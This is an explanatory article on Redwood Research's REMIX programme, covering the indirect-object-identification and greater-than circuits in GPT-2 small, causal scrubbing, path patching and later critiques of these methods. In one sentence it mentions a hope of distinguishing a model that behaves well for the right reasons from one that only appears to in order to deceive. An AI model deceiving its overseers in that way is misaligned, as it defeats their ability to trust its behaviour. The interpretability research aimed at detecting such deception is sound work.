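# REMIX and the indirect object identification circuit as a model for participant projects

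## What REMIX asked its participants to do

The Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) was a month-long research programme in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Redwood Research, a non-profit that had worked on AI safety since 2021, first ran it in Berkeley, California, in the winter of 2022-23. Participants needed no earlier experience of the field. In each project, they tried to work out how a small language model does one particular thing. The organisers expected most people to study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had released in 2019.

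One of the main examples participants could work from was Redwood's own study of a single kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Redwood's researchers used the term indirect object identification (IOI) for completing such a sentence with the recipient's name rather than repeating the giver's.

### The parts of a language model

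GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. After the sentence above, "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John".

The model has 12 layers between the tokens and the logits. At each token position it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. So for the model to predict "Mary" after the final "to", at least one attention head has to copy information about Mary to that position.

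A circuit is a subset of these parts and connections that is responsible for one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the paper on IOI, treats the whole model as a graph. Its nodes are heads and other components, and its edges are the interactions between them. The paper looks for the part of this graph that produces "Mary".

To learn whether a part belongs to the circuit, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with an uninformative value and see how the model's performance suffers. The crudest replacement is zero, but later layers may rely on a part's average output as a sort of constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They used the average instead, which removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt (such as which name a head passes on) and keeps whatever does not (such as the fact that it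 passes on a name). Researchers can also resample, replacing the output with the same part's output on another prompt. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on a vision model, researchers often don't state the replacement value, the metric or the set of reference prompts, even though all three affect the outcome.

### The month in Berkeley

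In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) announced the programme in October and expected to accept 30 to 50 people. Most would come in December or January and stay for at least a month, while a few team leaders would arrive early and stay for about two months. Redwood would cover housing and travel and pay participants for their time. Applicants had to be comfortable with Python and linear algebra, and they completed a form, programming tests and an interview. Anyone who did not know the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2, had to work through preparatory material and build one. The organisers also wanted people who had done empirical science in any field, including economics and biology, because participants would spend their days designing experiments and interpreting the results.

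The first week was for training in pairs from a prepared curriculum. On Monday participants would learn Redwood's software library by extracting the outputs of attention heads and intervening on them. On Tuesday and Wednesday they would study induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. They would move on to a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced on Thursday, and to the IOI results on Friday. In each case they would replicate something Redwood had already found.

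After that they would divide their time between investigating behaviours, reporting to the others, and reading and criticising each other's findings. Nobody had to bring a research plan, as Redwood staff directed the research by default. Participants would repeatedly look at the model until something suggested a hypothesis, test it, and make it more precise. One Redwood researcher described the usual result of a test as "I was kind of right but also kind of wrong".

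Redwood had not previously thought that a large group of newcomers could do this reliably. The field had no clear standard of evidence, so anyone checking a proposed explanation had to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth and then use their own judgement. Nadeau and colleagues would have expected unreliable results from dozens of projects running at once. By late 2022 they thought conditions had improved. They had finished examples to teach from (IOI, induction heads, the parentheses model), and their library made it quick to set up experiments that would be painful and error-prone with other tools. Most importantly, they had a common test, causal scrubbing. Participants could explore with any technique, but had to put all serious research through causal scrubbing before submitting it for internal review.

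### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Most tests of a circuit check whether certain parts matter. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what each part computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method, explains it with an invented network that takes in three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. The network has parts A, B and C, and a part D that combines their outputs. Suppose someone proposes that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second number is greater than 3, and D reports whether at least one check succeeded. According to this explanation, C and the third number don't matter.

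Such an explanation implies that many swaps ought to be harmless. If all that counts about A is whether the first number exceeds 3, then A's output on the input (5, 6, 7) should serve just as well when the network is working on (8, 0, 4). Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, starting from the output and moving back:

1. Draw an input at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true", and keep the label.
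2. According to the explanation, D reports "yes" on this input. Draw another input on which D should report "yes", say (8, 0, 4), and set out to compute D's output for that one.
3. On (8, 0, 4) the first check succeeds and the second fails. For A, draw any input whose first number is above 3, perhaps (6, 2, 9). For B, draw any input whose second number is 3 or less, perhaps (1, 3, 5). For C, draw any input whatever.
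4. A supposedly uses only the first number, so keep the 6 and fill the other two places from yet another random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping only its 3.
5. Run D on these mismatched pieces and measure how badly the network now predicts the label from step 1. Repeat with many draws and take the average.

If the explanation is right, the average error should be about the same as in the unmodified network. If A was also using the third number, step 4 has given it the wrong one, and the error will tend to rise. The number of inputs combined in a single run grows quickly as the explanation gets more detailed, and Redwood's fullest hypothesis for the parentheses model combined up to 51. Longer chains of parts make the method even harder to use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses,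 because the number of paths through a branching network grows exponentially and each path needs its own computation.

Redwood Research reported results as the percentage of performance recovered. For the parentheses model, 100% meant the error of the intact model and 0% meant the error after randomly shuffling the labels. The explanation named three heads. Two check whether the string opens correctly and has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the third checks the nesting. Specifying what the two counting heads depend on recovered 88% of performance, doing so for the nesting head instead recovered 84%, and doing both recovered 72%. The score fell because a more specific explanation allows more swaps, which expose more of its errors.

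The induction heads example shows how participants were meant to use the test while still looking for an answer. The first, textbook account recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised it to let the heads match on three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow some additional routes for information, and treat three heads in the earlier layer as a special case, which raised the figure to 86%.

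A high score still does not prove an explanation true. In the invented network, suppose that no input in the data has 4 as its first number. Then "greater than 3" and "greater than 4" sort the inputs identically, so no swap can distinguish the two explanations. A model may also contain parts that work against the right answer on the prompts under study. If an explanation leaves these out, scrubbing removes their harmful effect, and the resulting gain can hide the explanation's failure to include other, useful parts. Errors can also cancel in the average when the swaps improve the model's predictions on some inputs and worsen them on others. Redwood had only sketched a remedy, in which an adversary may add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. A test that could only reject explanations was still valuable for REMIX, since it would eliminate many bad ones before a reviewer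 had to think about them.

The standard is also hard to meet. Redwood preferred resampling to averages because a part of the model may never produce its average value, so an experimenter who substitutes it ends up testing a slightly different model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained to have very few connections, nonetheless uses averages, after finding even one half of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy. It argues that unnatural values should damage a model far more often than they help it, so averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That seems right, but it depends on which prompts supply the average, and the IOI researchers had already had trouble with that choice.

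### Why IOI was a good task to copy

Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and because a short algorithm solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They wanted to study a real language model, with all its other behaviours in the background, partly to see whether interpreting large models was hopeless. They looked for a crisp task because they thought an algorithm with discrete steps was more likely to correspond to discrete components, and to a single circuit rather than a loose collection of circuits.

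The task was also easy to experiment on. The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, so they could generate as many prompts as they liked and knew the position of every name. For each prompt, they could make a matching one with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The matching prompt has the same grammar but no single plausible recipient.

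The team first averaged each part's output over the IOI prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average still carried the information that a name was duplicated, and ablating the heads that detect duplication had little effect. Averaging over the matching three-name prompts solved this problem because those averages do not carry that information. The team also averaged only within a template, so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

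Finally, participants had a single number to track, the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples. On a prompt with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, so an ablation could have reduced the logit difference substantially while barely changing the number of correct answers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which also studies GPT-2 small, lists a continuous metric with room to change as one of its conditions for drawing causal conclusions from ablating a head. Another condition is a comparison with matched control heads, measured on data that wasn't used to choose the head.

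Before REMIX began, Redwood Research appealed online for more behaviours of this kind. It wanted behaviours that occur in ordinary training text and that a simple heuristic can describe, ideally one that a programmer could write as a short function. GPT-2 small also had to be able to perform them, and Redwood acknowledged that the model was not good at most things. Candidates included forming an acronym from a capitalised name, guessing an email address, numbering citations in order and making a verb agree with a distant subject. IOI was not the best fit on the list, because sentences like the one about Mary and John are much harder to find in a large body of text than acronyms, which a simple search pattern can pick out.

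*an introduction to language model interpretability*, a document from the REMIX training material, gives a reason for the second requirement. It describes a model as if it had a limited amount of complexity to divide among all the regularities in its training text. Some regularities need only memory, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". For others, including IOI, a simple algorithm does much better than memorised statistics because the answer is already in the prompt. Choosing between "is" and "was" as the next word depends on fuzzy matters like the likely tense of the sentence, so a model can only accumulate statistical rules of thumb, each a little better than the last. The document advises choosing a behaviour for which a simple algorithm exists and which the model is the right size to have learned in that form, since an algorithm is much easier to identify in a model's parts than a large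 collection of statistics.

### Looking under the streetlight

Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, set out the case against this approach in the announcement. Redwood had selected its behaviours because it thought they would be easy to explain. Shlegeris called this "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching only where the light is good. Redwood's preliminary attempts to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was" had pointed to a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris suspected that most of what language models do is like that, and that IOI and acronyms are exceptions. It was unclear how to apply the existing techniques to this messier behaviour, or even what a successful explanation would look like.

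The "is" and "was" work was preliminary, and Shlegeris offered the rest as a guess. But REMIX was poorly suited to proving the guess wrong, because projects that start from behaviours with a known simple heuristic cannot show how many behaviours have one. Shlegeris also thought it plausible that returns would fall off after about ten more studies of this type, fewer than a programme of 30 to 50 people might produce in one winter.

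Shlegeris still favoured going ahead, because each new example had so far been useful or interesting and this part of the problem looked solvable, even if it was not the most uncertain part. Nadeau and colleagues hoped to learn whether different models carry out the same behaviour in similar ways, and how good the available techniques were. More worked examples would also help anyone who wanted to automate the search. A longer-term hope was to tell apart two systems that behave identically in training, one for the right reasons and the other in order to deceive.

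Shlegeris expected the research to be worth the money and probably the organisers' time, but conceded that there were strong reasons to doubt this, because large groups rarely make progress by working on such things together. The decision therefore rested partly on what the announcement called more boring considerations. REMIX would train people, and Redwood might hire those who did valuable work. It would also give the organisers practice in running a large joint project, in case alignment research one day needs a huge one.

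## How GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object

GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John largely through 26 of its 144 attention heads. (An earlier abstract by Wang and colleagues, still on the conference website, gives 28.) Together, the heads carry out something close to a three-step algorithm: find the names, drop the repeated one, and output the other.

The researchers sorted the heads into seven groups. Head 9.6 below is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

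| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
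| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

The first three groups detect the repetition, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, and the name movers output the answer. The circuit matches the algorithm least closely at the first step, because no group produces a list of names.

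### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting from the logits. They first wanted to know which heads affect the logits directly, without going through other heads. Simply replacing a head's output cannot settle this, since every later head that reads the altered residual stream changes too. So they devised path patching, which replaces what one head sends to one destination and leaves its other routes alone. To measure the direct effect of head 9.9 on the logits:

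1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", and save every head's output.
2. Run the first sentence again with every head frozen at its saved output, except 9.9, which gets its output from the second sentence. Let the MLPs recompute. Record what reaches the destination, in this case the residual stream just before the logits.
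3. Run the first sentence a last time, insert the recorded value at the destination, recompute whatever comes after it, and see how far the logit difference has moved from its usual value.

Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The replacement sentences are the same three-name prompts used to compute the averages for ablation. Both methods use these prompts because they don't repeat a name.

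Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads, the name movers, give an average of 59% of their attention to the recipient's name. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the representations of names through each head's output weights and looked at the five highest-scoring tokens. The original name was among them more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These negative name movers also attend to names, but lower their scores. The researchers speculated that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when they are wrong.

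The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head's attention to each earlier position depends on how well the query at the current position matches the key at the earlier one. The content it then copies is called the value. Path patching to the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

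S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", and their output contains two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The researchers separated these by patching in outputs from altered sentences. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the position signal reversed, it fell to -0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing both signals gave -3.16. Across all six combinations they tried, the logit difference was roughly

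2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal,

where a signal counts as 1 if it is intact and -1 if it is reversed, and a random name counts as 0. GPT-2 small therefore avoids "John" mostly because of where the name stood, and less because of which name it is. The three-step algorithm doesn't mention this.

Finally, the researchers traced what the S-inhibition heads copy, which led them to the duplicate token and induction heads. An induction head normally raises the score of the token it finds, which would be "went" here. In this circuit its output instead helps to locate the first "John", but the researchers did not investigate how. They confirmed that the position signal comes from these early heads by patching in the heads' outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with altered positions did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences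 where only the name changed did less than 8% as much.

The circuit contains no MLPs because the researchers left them running throughout. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all the MLPs after the first layer together reduced the logit difference to -1.1. The MLPs evidently do something necessary that the circuit does not describe, and they may matter even more in other models. One follow-up project listed in Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed by the paper's co-author Arthur Conmy, is to study GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that does IOI by composing MLPs.

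### The backup heads

To make sure they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now wrote the answer. Using an arbitrary cut-off, the researchers kept the eight with the largest effects that did not belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

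They guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a model and so rewards redundancy. Later evidence suggests that dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the two negative name movers as heads that lower the score of a token the model is already about to predict. They have less to suppress when something earlier has lowered that score, so ablating 10.7 often leads 11.10 to suppress more. This is a form of self-repair, and weaker versions of it also occur in models trained without dropout. Self-repair also occurs on ordinary training text, not just in sentences about names. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes and found that later parts compensated. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly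 between prompts, sometimes exceeding what the ablation had removed.

Ablating heads one at a time can therefore badly underestimate their importance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, while removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Their method ranks heads by how much more each one matters once the name movers are gone. It ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups, so the backups seem tied specifically to the name movers.

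It is less clear that the backups switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were pulling against the name movers all along, and that an ablation merely releases this opposition. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to -1 (reversed). A part that switches on should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough and then rise. They mostly found straight lines:

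contribution = constant + slope × λ.

A part with a negative slope is a counterweight, which helps more as the signal weakens. If the constant and the slope cancel at λ = 1, the part appears inactive in the intact model even though it has no dormant mechanism to activate. Most of this evidence comes from true-or-false questions asked of four larger models. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit a line, all with negative slopes. The other three remain unexplained.

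### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three tests. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) is the average when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. K is a set of heads to remove from both the model and the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without them.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, the incompleteness score, should be small for every K inside C.
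- Minimality: for every head v in C there should be some K, not containing v, for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Against the full model's logit difference of 3.56, the circuit's faithfulness score was 0.46, which means it kept 87%.

Faithfulness alone is not enough, as the paper shows with an imaginary model. The model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run side by side, and it succeeds if either does. A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit but has missed half the mechanism. The completeness test reveals the omission when K is the whole of C₁. Removing K leaves the proposed circuit empty, so it fails, while the full model still succeeds through C₂.

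The backup heads made completeness a practical concern. The researchers also tested a simpler circuit with fewer early heads and no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, nominally better than that of the full 26-head circuit. It failed on completeness, because the model performed much better than the simpler circuit when the researchers removed the same heads from both, whether they chose the heads at random or removed a whole group.

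The 26-head circuit passed those two versions of the test. There were too many possible sets K to try them all, so the researchers also ran a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. The score reached 3.09 (coincidentally also 87% of 3.56). One of the sets it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers could not interpret such mixtures, so they could tell that the circuit was missing something but not what. The simpler circuit did about equally badly on this search.

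All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some barely. With the name movers and negative heads already removed, also removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of just over 1% of the original difference. The test counts any effect a head has in the most favourable setting, so passing is weak evidence that the head matters in normal operation.

### Misleading the model

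If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the recipient's name should confuse it. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested this by inserting a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

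The prediction was correct, although Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The result is also evidence that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. Both names occur twice in these examples, so dropping every repeated name would leave nothing to output, yet the model was right more than three-quarters of the time. In 2024 other researchers tested the circuit on altered prompt formats. GPT-2 small reused the same heads and added some connections, so the set of heads has held up better than the three-step algorithm.

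### How the circuit fared in later tests

Reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, were not satisfied with the paper's claims. The programme chairs asked for a substantial rewrite and a more critical account of the limitations because some claims were overstated or poorly supported.

Alexandre Variengien, one of the lead authors, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, Redwood's standard for REMIX projects. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when the MLPs could pass on anything along its paths, and 22% in a stricter version that allowed only direct interactions between its heads. By the standard participants had to meet, the programme's main worked example therefore explained at best half of the effect. Results also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first experiment and 64 in the second.

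Even the 87% depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that Wang and colleagues described a circuit made of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, still at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the specified ones. The score also rose when each average was computed from more three-name prompts. Even when the average score was good, the circuit scored far too high on some prompts and far too low on others.

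The circuit usually fails to reproduce the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the circuit on 26,000 prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.3% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 14% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the correct answer. The gap remained when they compared errors with correct answers where the model's choice between the two names was equally close, so near-ties that a small disturbance could tip don't alone explain it.

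They then searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back. Restoring 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Many of these errors depended on the object in the sentence. Changing the object John was giving, such as "bone", to "snack" in the information that the restored heads passed on corrected 107 of the 137 recovered errors. The object changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. The original heads are still involved, but a circuit chosen for its average success leaves out some of what determines the model's choice.

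The same behaviour also doesn't guarantee the same circuit in another model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They replaced a set's outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. This took three heads in GPT-2 small, but two in five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in the random seed used in training. Three is far fewer than the circuit's 26 heads because the rest of the model was still running, so these heads only had to carry the answer, not work it out. The models were all between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, so their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

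A model trained only on IOI can be much simpler. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without MLPs on sequences of symbols. Each sequence contains two names, a repeat of one of them, and then a marker, after which the model must output the other name. With one layer and one head, the model split its prediction evenly between the two names. With two heads, it was always right. One head mostly raises the scores of both names, and the other mostly raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. When the model sums the heads' outputs, their effects on the wrong name's score cancel.

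The basic logic of IOI therefore does not require 26 heads, several layers or any backup heads. Adhikari suggests that circuits in models like GPT-2 may be overly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. The experiment is compatible with that idea but does not test it. It used only six names, and every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy shows that two heads can represent the solution but not that they would generalize to unfamiliar names. GPT-2 small has to pick out names from ordinary English, in sentences of varying structure, with heads that also serve other purposes. The two-head solution is not evidence that GPT-2 small's 26 heads contain one too.

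## The greater-than circuit found by REMIX participants

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) traces this behaviour to a small set of attention heads and MLPs. It follows the IOI study more closely than any other published REMIX project does. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did the work as part of the programme, supervised by Alexandre Variengien, a lead author on the IOI paper. The paper credits REMIX with many of the ideas and techniques used.

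### Measuring "greater than"

Like the IOI researchers, Hanna and colleagues generated their prompts from a template. They combined 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", with random start years. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "1732" into "17" and "32" but keeps "1700" as a single token, so "17" followed by "00" never occurs in the model's input from ordinary text. The researchers therefore left out years that form one token. They also kept the last two digits of the start year between 02 and 98, so every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

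This task can have dozens of right answers, unlike an IOI prompt, which has one right name and one wrong one. A difference between two logits would leave out most of these answers, so the researchers defined two new measures. Let YY be the last two digits of the start year, and p(y) the probability that the model gives to the two-digit number y.

- Probability difference: the sum of p(y) for all y > YY, minus the sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY.
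- Cutoff sharpness: p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1).

Suppose that after "1732" a model gives probabilities of 0.04 to 31, 0.06 to 32, 0.30 to 33, 0.35 to 40 and 0.20 to 50, with the last 0.05 going to tokens that aren't two-digit numbers. The years after 32 add up to 0.85 and the other two to 0.10, so the probability difference is 0.75, or 75%. The cutoff sharpness is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

The second measure is meant to detect a model that ignores the start year. A model that always answered "99" would have a perfect probability difference, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for almost every start year.

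Across 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most probable answer was always a valid year. The probabilities fell 15 to 20 years after the start year, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties last in the training text.

### Tracing the circuit

For their replacement prompts, the researchers changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A part of the model that receives this prompt can still work as usual, but it promotes all years after 01, including 02 to 32, which the original prompt rules out.

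They then worked backwards from the logits with path patching, as the IOI researchers had, but this time they tested the 12 MLPs as well as the 144 heads. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. But MLPs cannot move information between positions, so some head has to bring information from "32" forward to the final "17". Further patching showed that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8 (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11).

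At the final position, these seven heads attend to the "32". To see how the heads affect the prediction, the researchers multiplied each head's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its residual stream into logits, a technique known as the logit lens. The heads raised the logit of the start year more than that of any other token, so on their own they would make the model predict that the war ended in the year it began.

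Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit. Induction heads make sense here because "32" followed the earlier "17".

The MLPs turn this single marked year into a range. The researchers patched each MLP's direct path to the logits and, separately, its paths through later MLPs, and measured how much performance dropped in each case.

| MLP | Pattern in its output | Drop, direct route | Drop, through later MLPs |
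|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Follows the start year, with no "greater than" pattern | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises the years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises the years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after it | Not reported | No such route |

MLP 8 thus mostly prepares information for the others, and MLPs 9 to 11 do the comparison between them.

For the main test, Hanna and colleagues fed the normal prompt to the model only along the circuit's connections, and the 01 prompt everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, it was −36.6%. This is probably negative rather than zero because the circuit still runs on the 01 prompt and promotes years after 01, many of which are wrong for most start years.

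The reverse experiment is also some evidence against backups, which had made the IOI circuit so hard to complete. If GPT-2 small had a second, equally strong mechanism for this task outside the circuit, the model should have performed better. A weaker one could still be there, outweighed by the wrong answers coming from the circuit.

Most of this method comes from the IOI study, including the template, the matched replacement prompts, the continuous measure, and the search backwards from the output. The test is stricter in one way, since it restricts individual connections instead of ablating whole heads. But the paper has no counterpart to the IOI study's greedy search for missing parts or its minimality test, and it reports no causal scrubbing score, although that was the standard test at REMIX. It therefore gives stronger evidence about which connections matter than about what information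 each one carries.

### Inside MLP 10

The main novelty was the analysis of MLPs, whose role Wang and colleagues had left unexplained. In the greater-than task, the MLPs perform the central step of comparing years, so a circuit without them would have included the heads that copy a year but would not have explained the comparison.

They looked most closely at MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. They patched the neurons one at a time and found that most have almost no direct effect on the task. None of the others computes "greater than" by itself, and none could, because each neuron raises and lowers scores in a fixed pattern. The prompt determines how active the neuron is, which only scales the pattern, but "greater than" requires a pattern with a different shape for every start year.

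A sum of neurons can have that flexibility. For example, one neuron might raise all years after 30 and be active when the start year is 30 or later, while another lowers all years up to 60 and is active when the start year is 60 or later. With a start year of 30, only the first neuron is active, so the years after 30 are raised. With a start year of 60, both are active, and the second cancels the first for the years from 31 to 60, so only the years after 60 are raised.

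The real neurons are less regular. The fourth most important one makes late years more likely whatever the start year, and the third has no effect for start years between about 10 and 50. But together the ten most important neurons produce a rough "greater than", and the top 100 or 200 produce a much sharper one.

### Other prompts and another model

Hanna and colleagues next tested whether the circuit worked for "greater than" in general or only for one kind of sentence. They ran it on other prompts, again with everything outside it disabled. On "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. On prompts about a price that ranges from $1732 to an unfinished amount beginning with "$17", it recovered 88.9%.

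The greater-than circuit did worse on a rising list of numbers (1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17), scoring 67.8%. On this task, GPT-2 small used the whole circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding these to the circuit raised the score to 90.3%.

The model also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still uses the circuit to predict a later year. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which should count down. Disabling parts of the circuit on these prompts improves the answers. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model relies on a different set of heads and MLPs and repeats "32".

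When given a short list of random years, the model tends to predict a larger number next, again using this circuit, even though the list calls for no particular order. This tendency weakens as the list grows and is gone by 20 numbers. The circuit looks more like a default for continuing a series of numbers than a comparison the model makes when the meaning requires one.

Later research makes it less certain that one circuit serves several prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified the most important connections separately for each prompt. On several tasks, including greater-than and IOI, GPT-2 small used different circuits for different sentence templates. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

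This could be consistent with the 98.8%. Hanna and colleagues asked whether a circuit from one template still works on another, while Wu and colleagues compared lists of connections. Two lists can differ considerably and both work if each includes many connections the task doesn't need.

The greater-than circuit does seem to contain many connections it doesn't need. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues removed around half of its connections, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful to the full model. Both circuits failed the three strictest tests, which require that the circuit match the full model, that nothing useful remain once it is removed, and that no connection be redundant. Yet both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the researchers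 who identified them had found something real, even if they hadn't found its exact boundaries.

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that it gives valid end years 87.7% as much probability as GPT-2 small does. On IOI, however, it prefers the right name only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

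Its head 4.1 has almost the same attention pattern as GPT-2 small's head 9.1, with an average correlation of 0.945. In the original account, 9.1 only passes the start year to the MLPs, which do the comparison. The matching heads therefore show that this step survived. Faumi and Sumanathilaka instead call 9.1 a comparison head and conclude that the comparison moved to an earlier layer, but they acknowledge that they have not verified the rest of the chain.

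### Arithmetic or memory

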